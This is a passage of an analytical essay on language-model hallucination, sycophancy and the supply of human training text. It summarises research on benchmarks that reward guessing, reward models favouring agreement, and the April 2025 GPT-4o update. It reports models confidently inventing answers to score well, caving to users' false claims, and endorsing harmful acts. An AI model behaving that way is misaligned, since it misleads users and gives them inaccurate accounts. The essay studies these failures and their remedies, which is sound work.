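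A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. If it always answers "I don't know" to the birthday question, it makes no errors, but $\delta$ rises to 1 because people in the example always state the date. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for base models. To show that it is not inevitable in general, they describe a system that uses a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

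### The rate of facts seen only once

Developers can estimate from the training text how many facts a model will be missing. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a collection of documents mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three obscure people once each. Three of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so about 30% of further mentions should concern people whose birthdays are not yet in the collection.

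Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, where no pattern connects one answer to another. They assume that each question $c$ has a single right answer, picked at random and independently of the others, and only one way to write it. If a share $\text{sr}$ of the $N$ training examples are singletons, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

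where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of them singletons, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points. A calibrated base model would then get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With only a million examples, the guarantee drops to about 8%. They also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate, so for facts of this kind the estimate is nearly exact. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once. They matter because they indicate how many others it never saw.

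Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version of this result that did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. Their example of an arbitrary fact was that someone had eaten a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They note that the bound does not explain arithmetic errors, since rules determine the answers. It also does not explain why models so notoriously invent books and articles, since most publications appear in many places on the web. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the reason for these invented references, since a network's parameters have to store much else besides titles.

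*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains that the earlier framework defines a fact as anything the distribution of documents can contain, with no separate notion of truth. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. A newly proved theorem would count as a hallucination, so the framework cannot distinguish error from discovery. The 2025 version can distinguish them because its set of valid strings may include truths that nobody has written down.

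The bound greatly weakens the inherited-error claim for arbitrary facts. Even if someone corrected every false sentence on the web, a base model would still invent birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, that adding more admissions of ignorance to the text would not solve the problem either. A calibrated model answers a given question with "I don't know" about as often as that answer appears in the text. But writers admit ignorance about what they themselves don't know, which may differ from what the model doesn't know.

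It is still unclear how much false text, rare facts and rewarded guesses each contribute to a deployed model's hallucinations. The proof sets a minimum for base models under ideal conditions, and neither version of the paper estimates each source's share in a deployed model.

### Tests that reward a guess

Later training could in principle teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 20% confident in an answer scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining, and guessing is the better choice at any confidence above zero. If the test deducted 3 points for a wrong answer, the same guess would score $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.2$ points on average, so the model would do better to decline.

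With confidence $p$ and a penalty of $L$ points for a wrong answer, a guess earns $p - (1-p)L$ points on average. This is better than leaving the answer blank only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$.

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
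| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but perhaps less than for an answer rated fair despite containing invented facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the work, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it was wrong almost three times as often. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and declining scored 0, the newer model would average −0.56 points per question and o4-mini −2.01, so both would score higher by declining every question.

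In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison and then told both models to make their best guess every time. The newer model's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, while its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The instruction led it to answer about 62% of the questions that it had previously declined, measured as a share of all questions, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 percentage points, so it had mostly been right to decline them.

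They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. The model answers each question twice, compares its answers and declines to respond if they disagree. Judging from the reported scores, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of the questions, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer aiming for the top of an accuracy ranking would therefore have reason to leave this remedy out.

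### Hallucination rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models independently, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13.

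The best scores have risen quickly since. In late April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but an index of only 20. In early September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Around the start of October, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%.

The index is essentially right answers minus wrong ones, so these figures also give a rough estimate of how often each model was wrong. The calculation below ignores partly correct answers.

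| Model and date of result | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 54% | about 41% | about 5% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | about 37% | about 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, October 2026 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | at most 66% | at most 12% | at least 22% | 54 |

Between Google's two models, wrong answers fell by at least 29 percentage points, while right answers rose by at most 12, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer more often. This fits the argument that much hallucination depends on what a model does when it lacks knowledge. But even the best models get a substantial share of hard questions wrong.

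Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. A model with little knowledge can still have a low rate if it declines nearly every question it can't answer. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the listing, at 1%. OpenAI similarly notes that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

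### Whether reinforcement learning on checked answers helps

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could increase or reduce hallucination. A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else has the same flaw as the benchmarks, and here the score directly changes the model's parameters. Training on mathematics or code does not reward invented birthdays, but it might teach a general habit of always answering. But a model that has learned to reason at length can also check its work and may notice when it does not know something.

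Reasoning models have a mixed record on hallucination. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined questions more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that, on questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for o1, although o3 also gave more correct answers than o1. A later reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, had about a third of o4-mini's error rate on SimpleQA.

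The models in these comparisons differ in size, data and several kinds of training, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of checked rewards. But reasoning models can have very different error rates, which suggests that how a developer treats uncertainty matters more than whether it trains with checked rewards.

Reasoning helps more clearly when the answer can be worked out. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. V3's errors probably came from processing text as tokens, several letters at a time, a problem R1 avoided by spelling the word out. Reasoning would not help R1 give a stranger's birthday, because a birthday can't be worked out.

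### Is next-token prediction itself at fault?

Some critics blame hallucination on the fact that language models generate text one token at a time. Once a model has produced "Adam Kalai was born on", it is committed to giving a date, even if it hasn't learned the correct one. Kalai and Vempala reply that any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities, and that the loss for a document is the sum of the losses for its tokens. A system that generated whole documents at once, but fitted the same distribution equally well, would produce the same falsehoods equally often.

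That answer holds only if computation is unlimited, as they acknowledge. A real network may start a sentence without having worked out whether it can finish it truthfully. The critics are also right in a broader sense, because the bound implies that pretraining's objective, matching the distribution of text, is to blame. It also shows that predicting one token at a time is not essential to the problem.

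Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues that points to a deeper trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The database with a calculator avoids hallucination by producing only a small part of that range. It shows that hallucination is not logically inevitable, but few people would call it a route to general intelligence.

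### Whether better grading would be enough

Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. Their own experiment gives reason to doubt that this is enough. When they told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how each answer would be scored, the models declined more often as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so each would have done better by declining every question. Telling the models the rules did not make them good at judging what they knew. Training them under such rules might, but the experiment only changed the prompts.

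Everyday use also differs from a test. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely say how confident an answer should be, so a model would have to infer from the context how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a wrong guess about an acronym's meaning does less harm than one about a lift's weight limit.

Public rankings also probably constrain developers less than the argument implies. OpenAI cut its small model's errors on SimpleQA by about two thirds, with a two-point loss of accuracy, when most major benchmarks still gave no credit for declining to answer. Developers choose their own training rewards, and customers who need reliable answers give them a reason to penalise guessing whatever the leaderboards measure.

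### Would a system trained without human text escape?

The bound applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to examples and generates from it, whether the examples are sentences or sensor readings. For example, a model trained only on camera footage might have to continue a video in which someone opens a door to a room the model has never seen. If the model is calibrated, it would show a plausible room that most likely differs from the real one.

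A program that learns Go by playing against itself avoids this problem, but only because the rules of Go determine everything it needs to know. A general intelligence has to deal with facts that it can't derive from rules, such as which valve a technician closed yesterday, and removing human text from its training would not supply those facts.

Learning from consequences could still reduce the guessing. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty in life outside school, where a bluff can embarrass them. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards might train an artificial system to do the same, if they penalise a wrong guess more than declining to answer. However, a developer can build the same penalty into a language model's training, so this is an argument for a particular kind of reward more than for moving away from human data.

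A system that can act can also check before it answers, for instance by opening a door before describing the room behind it. Language models with web search already do something similar, and search reduces their hallucinations. But when the search finds nothing, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing.

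## Sycophancy: human text, human ratings and user feedback

A model can also state a falsehood just after giving the right answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly named China. When the user doubted this and asked whether it was sure, the model apologised and changed its answer to India. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation, since the model had first answered correctly. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear sycophancy. Many of them blame training on human approval, so sycophancy is a test of Silver and Sutton's warning about using human judgement as a reward.

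### Agreement, flattery and endorsement

Sycophancy covers several behaviours. A model may agree with a false statement, as GPT-4 did. It may flatter the user, for instance by praising an argument more warmly once the user claims to have written it. Or it may endorse bad conduct, by telling someone who kept a friend waiting out of spite that they did nothing wrong.

A model can flatter a user while contradicting what the user said. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you." A test that only counts agreement with statements would miss this. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, so two studies can disagree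 because they measured different things.

Agreement is often correct, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified.

### Whether base models are sycophantic

Ethan Perez and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2022, mainly on models from Anthropic. Each prompt began with a short biography in which an imaginary user revealed a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a multiple-choice question with one answer that matched that view. With two possible answers, a model that ignored the biography would match the user about half the time. The largest models strongly favoured the user's answer, and models without preference training did so about as much as models with it. Perez and colleagues thought web text could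 explain this, because people on discussion sites often talk to others who share their views.

In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist gave the questions about language research to OpenAI's models and got a very different result. The base model davinci-002 gave the user's answer an average probability of 53.5%, barely above chance, and bigger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. An OpenAI researcher measured 56.7% for the GPT-4 base model. Two models that OpenAI had trained further, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

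Perez and colleagues counted how often the user's answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist averaged its probability. When nostalgebraist recalculated the results using the first method, they changed little. Adding the words "I believe the best answer is" to the prompt, as Perez and colleagues had done, moved the scores by no more than about three percentage points. Another possible explanation was that Anthropic's supposed base models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said they had not.

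That leaves the pretraining text as the most likely explanation, although nobody has tested it. A base model's answer depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles, and one model might continue a dialogue as a support group while another continues it as a debate. The same model could also agree with the user in one format and argue in another, so a single sycophancy score for a base model may not mean much.

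Sharma and colleagues found that the model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. It had already gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from web text and how much from the example answers used in fine-tuning.

### What human raters prefer

Sharma and colleagues studied what raters reward using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human ratings collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured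 truthful answers.

Their second experiment used 266 popular misconceptions. For each one, the researchers generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then used the reward model from Claude 2's training to compare that answer with corrections. The sycophantic answer beat a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. Human raters, who were not allowed to look anything up, also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

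The 95% figure probably overstates the appeal of agreement, because it comes from comparing a polished, persuasive answer with a correction that gives no detail. The result for hard misconceptions is more worrying, because it supports Silver and Sutton's claim that a rater's understanding limits what a system can learn from ratings.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta repeated the analysis of ratings with a measure that accounts for whether the user was right. They used HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by members of the public on answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less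 agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two answers agreed with the user equally. Raters often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is what a developer would want. When the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters still clearly preferred the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The ratings therefore create some pressure towards sycophancy, but how much depends heavily on the raters and their instructions. Even if raters prefer agreement only when the user is right, a reward model may learn to score agreement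 highly whether or not the user is right.

Reward models do seem to make this mistake. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions where each model scored the right answer highest if the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The older DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%. A chat model trained with one of these reward models may be more or less sycophantic than the reward model itself.

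### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a weak bias in the ratings can have a large effect on the model. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before preference training, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score. Preference training usually penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, so the ideal outcome is

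$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes for reward. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user's false belief has one score and every correction has another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta \Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the score for agreement minus the score for correction.

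Suppose raters prefer agreement with a false belief over correction 60% of the time. Under the usual formula for turning ratings into scores, agreement scores higher by $\Delta = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Let $\beta$ measure how strongly the developer optimises for these scores. A model that initially agreed 20% of the time would agree 27% of the time after training with $\beta = 1$, and 65% with $\beta = 5$. If it initially agreed only 1% of the time, $\beta = 5$ would raise that to about 7%. The result therefore depends on the ratings, on how strongly the developer optimises for them and on how often the model already agreed after earlier training stages.

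Even if corrections score higher on average, a few flattering answers with very high scores can dominate once $\beta$ is large. With the same reward model, sycophancy could therefore fall under light training and rise under heavier training.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

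They also suspect that ratings are most biased when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may hold the misconception that the answer should correct. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims fits this idea, but HH-RLHF had the larger overall preference for agreement, even though its raters were paid workers asked to imagine that they had written the requests. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

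### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using feedback from users who had rated answers to their own questions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

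OpenAI trains such a model with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

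This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the evidence that thumbs data caused the problem is weaker than many retellings make it seem. But pretraining text is unlikely to have caused such a sudden change, because OpenAI describes these updates as new rounds of post-training.

None of the tests that OpenAI required a model to pass before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but users' approval cannot show that a model has become too eager to please them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the user data were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

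The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Is a thumbs-up a grounded reward?

The episode seems to support Silver and Sutton's warning. A user who clicks thumbs-up on advice about a quarrel has not yet followed it, so the model is rewarded for an answer that feels good before anyone knows whether the advice works.

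Yet Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of grounded signals, next to profit, exam results and energy consumption. This makes sense for a chatbot, because its action is the reply, the user is part of its environment, and the click is a real effect of the reply. Grounding alone therefore doesn't make a reward safe to optimise. The effect also has to be one the user would still care about later, such as whether the quarrel ended.

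They offer a partial answer. Because they doubt that a single signal could steer a general-purpose system, they propose a reward function that combines several signals according to the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps. But their proposal uses feedback such as the user's satisfaction to adjust the combination and correct its mistakes, so approval would control how the other signals are used. OpenAI was also combining several signals in April 2025, and its account suggests that their relative weights caused the trouble.

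The episode is also awkward for defenders of human feedback, because OpenAI collected more feedback from its users and the product got worse. But the warning also came from human testers, who knew how the model was supposed to behave. People with time and a clear standard may catch flattery that users miss when they are the ones being flattered.

### How far models side with users

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. When users described harmful acts such as deception or forging a signature,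 47% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the act.

The comparison depends on which people the models should resemble. The human answers were popular Reddit comments and responses from professional advice columnists, which may be blunter than most people's answers and probably reflect American norms. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for those released in the autumn of 2026.

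Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how sycophantic answers affect people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiments measured participants' intentions but not what they did afterwards. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not significantly weaken its effect on these judgements.

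Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. The difference is modest, but a developer who trains on such ratings rewards the model for flattery.

Some sycophancy also depends on the information about the user in a model's context. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a set of prompts designed to invite agreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A past conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person was not the user, whereas long analytical text lowered it slightly. The models were not retrained between these conditions, so better ratings alone may not remove this kind of sycophancy.

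### Which remedies have worked

Penalising sycophancy directly has had the best results so far. In training GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward, according to its August 2025 system card. On OpenAI's own test, the average sycophancy score fell by nearly two thirds, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In an early sample of real conversations, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. The two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI designed both the penalty and the test, so it is uncertain how much of the drop the penalty caused.

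Changing the reward model can also help. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. Choosing the best of several answers with this modified reward model gave less sycophantic results than with the original. They also tested an ideal reward model that always scored truthful answers higher. On the hardest misconceptions, when choosing from 4,096 answers intended to be sycophantic, the original reward model chose a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. The ideal one still did so about 25% of the time, since it can't choose a truthful answer if none was generated.

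Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from reward models by finding a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponded to a bias and subtracting it. This worked reasonably well for a bias against answers that admit uncertainty, which matters for hallucination. It failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses. The networks seem to represent agreeing with the user and being helpful in much the same way.

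Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop preference training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. They have not tested this penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect when a model agrees with false beliefs. At best, the model would still have the sycophancy it started with, including any it had learned from text.

### Human approval without human text

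Anthropic's early models suggest that pretraining text can make a model sycophantic, but OpenAI's base models indicate that it doesn't always do so. Human ratings add a preference for agreement that is slight on average but strong in some situations. The largest recorded jump in sycophancy came when OpenAI gave immediate user approval more weight, although the company never isolated the effect of that change. On this evidence, sycophancy comes mainly from what developers reward, so it gives only limited support to the claim that models inherit their errors from human writing.

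A system that had never read human text could also become sycophantic. Suppose a household robot learns entirely by trial and error, with its owner's approval as the reward. If the owner is more pleased to hear that the boiler is fine than that it needs a repair, training will favour good news whenever the robot happens to report it. The equation for preference training still applies, because it requires only that the robot has some initial chance of flattering and gets a higher reward when it does. A model trained on text may start with a higher chance because it has read many examples of flattery, but the robot can find the behaviour by accident.

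Replacing the human raters with a language model does not necessarily prevent sycophancy either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an automatic judge. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony than when the instructions downplayed them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

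A proof checker or a unit test avoids the problem as long as it measures the right thing, because the user's opinion doesn't affect the result. Advice about a quarrel has no such checker. The nearest equivalent would be to find out months later whether the two people had made up, but that is slow, and the outcome is private and depends partly on the other person. Asking the user to rate the advice again then might not help much, because a user whom the model had flattered could still believe they were right.

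## Whether the supply of useful human text is limiting progress

Users produce new ratings every day, but the text used in pretraining took centuries to accumulate. Silver and Sutton think the useful part of that text is nearly used up. Ilya Sutskever made a similar point in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He said computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet".

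### How much text there is

A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 shows why a fixed supply of text would matter. They trained several hundred language models and found that the pretraining loss of a network with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, roughly followed

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text, $D$, grows. If $D$ stops growing, even an infinitely large network cannot bring the loss below $E + B/D^{\beta}$.

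With the fitted values, the third term is about 0.08 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.04 at 300 trillion. These figures extrapolate far beyond the tested runs, but they suggest that returns diminish steeply, since twenty times as much text would lower the loss by only about 0.05. The formula also assumes that text quality and the training method stay the same. Improving either would change $A$, $B$ and the two exponents.

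The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI. They put the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. They projected the growth of training sets and forecast that developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained smaller networks on more text than the most efficient use of computing power requires.

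The first version of their paper, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. They revised the date to a later one partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved as useful as books and other curated sources, and partly because models could benefit from training on the same text several times.

At the end of 2026, the later forecast is still unresolved. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or 5% of the estimated stock. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, or 12%, though some of those were synthetic. The leading American companies do not publish the size of their training sets, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about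 $6ND$ operations, and Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of $10^{26}$ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens. Developers now often use far more tokens per parameter, so the true number could be several times higher, and that count would include repeated tokens.

### Making the same text go further

The simplest way to get more training from a limited supply of text is to repeat it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on a dataset up to four times lowered the loss almost as much as training on the same quantity of new text. Further repeats helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

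Filtering reduces the quantity of text but raises its quality. In 2024, Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu by having a language model grade web pages for educational value, training a small classifier on the grades, and using the classifier to select 1.3 trillion tokens from a collection of 15 trillion. Models trained on the selection did clearly better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the same number of tokens from the full collection.

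Developers also have models rewrite good passages in different words. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, compared this with repeating the originals while developing Kimi K2 in 2025. A model trained ten times on the original passages scored about 24% on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, while one trained once on each of ten different rewrites scored about 29%. The rewrites contained no new facts, so the gain came from learning the existing ones better.

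Fully synthetic text goes further, because a model writes new exercises, explanations and dialogues. Synthetic text made up about 40% of the training mix for Microsoft's phi-4, a small model from December 2024, and GPT-4o wrote much of it. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on a test of graduate-level science, 56% to 51%, and on competition mathematics, 80% to 75%. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3% to GPT-4o's 39%. A small network has less room for facts, which explains some of that gap. The results also fit the idea that synthetic text is better suited to teaching skills such as algebra, since a model can keep writing new practice problems but can't supply facts it never learned, such as a person's birthday.

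AI companies can still get new human text. OpenAI has paid publishers such as News Corp for access to their articles, and Anthropic bought millions of printed books and scanned them. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. These sources probably won't increase the supply many times over, so if training sets keep growing, more of the growth will have to come from text that models write.

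### What happens when models learn from their own output

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the danger of training models on generated text in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained a second model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. The later models did worse on real articles. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits.

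Rare content disappears first. If a fact appears in a share $p$ of all documents, the probability that a sample of $M$ documents leaves it out is

$$(1-p)^M$$

A random sample of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of missing a fact that appears in one document in a thousand. If the sample misses it, the next model can't learn the fact or pass it on. Common content survives much longer, so early generations can seem to work well while they are losing unusual knowledge. Later, the models' errors build up and the text stops resembling the original. The facts most at risk are the ones people seldom write down, which is also why base models already hallucinate about them.

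This experiment replaced the human text at every step, which no developer has reason to do. In a variant where each generation kept 10% of the original articles, Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues studied a more realistic case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), where each generation's output is added to everything collected before. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that the error after $n$ generations is

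$$\text{replacing: } n\,\epsilon_1 \qquad\qquad \text{adding: } \epsilon_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < 1.65\,\epsilon_1$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the error of the first model, trained on real data alone. After ten generations, replacement has made the error ten times as large, while addition has made it about 1.5 times as large, and it can hardly get worse. Their experiments with small language models that wrote children's stories showed the same contrast.

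Adding synthetic data to real data avoids a runaway collapse, but the later models are still slightly worse than the first. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) reports a worse result. In the simplified models it analysed, even 1% synthetic data in the mix could mean that enlarging the training set eventually stopped helping. The analysis treats synthetic data as a slightly wrong copy of real data that nobody has checked.

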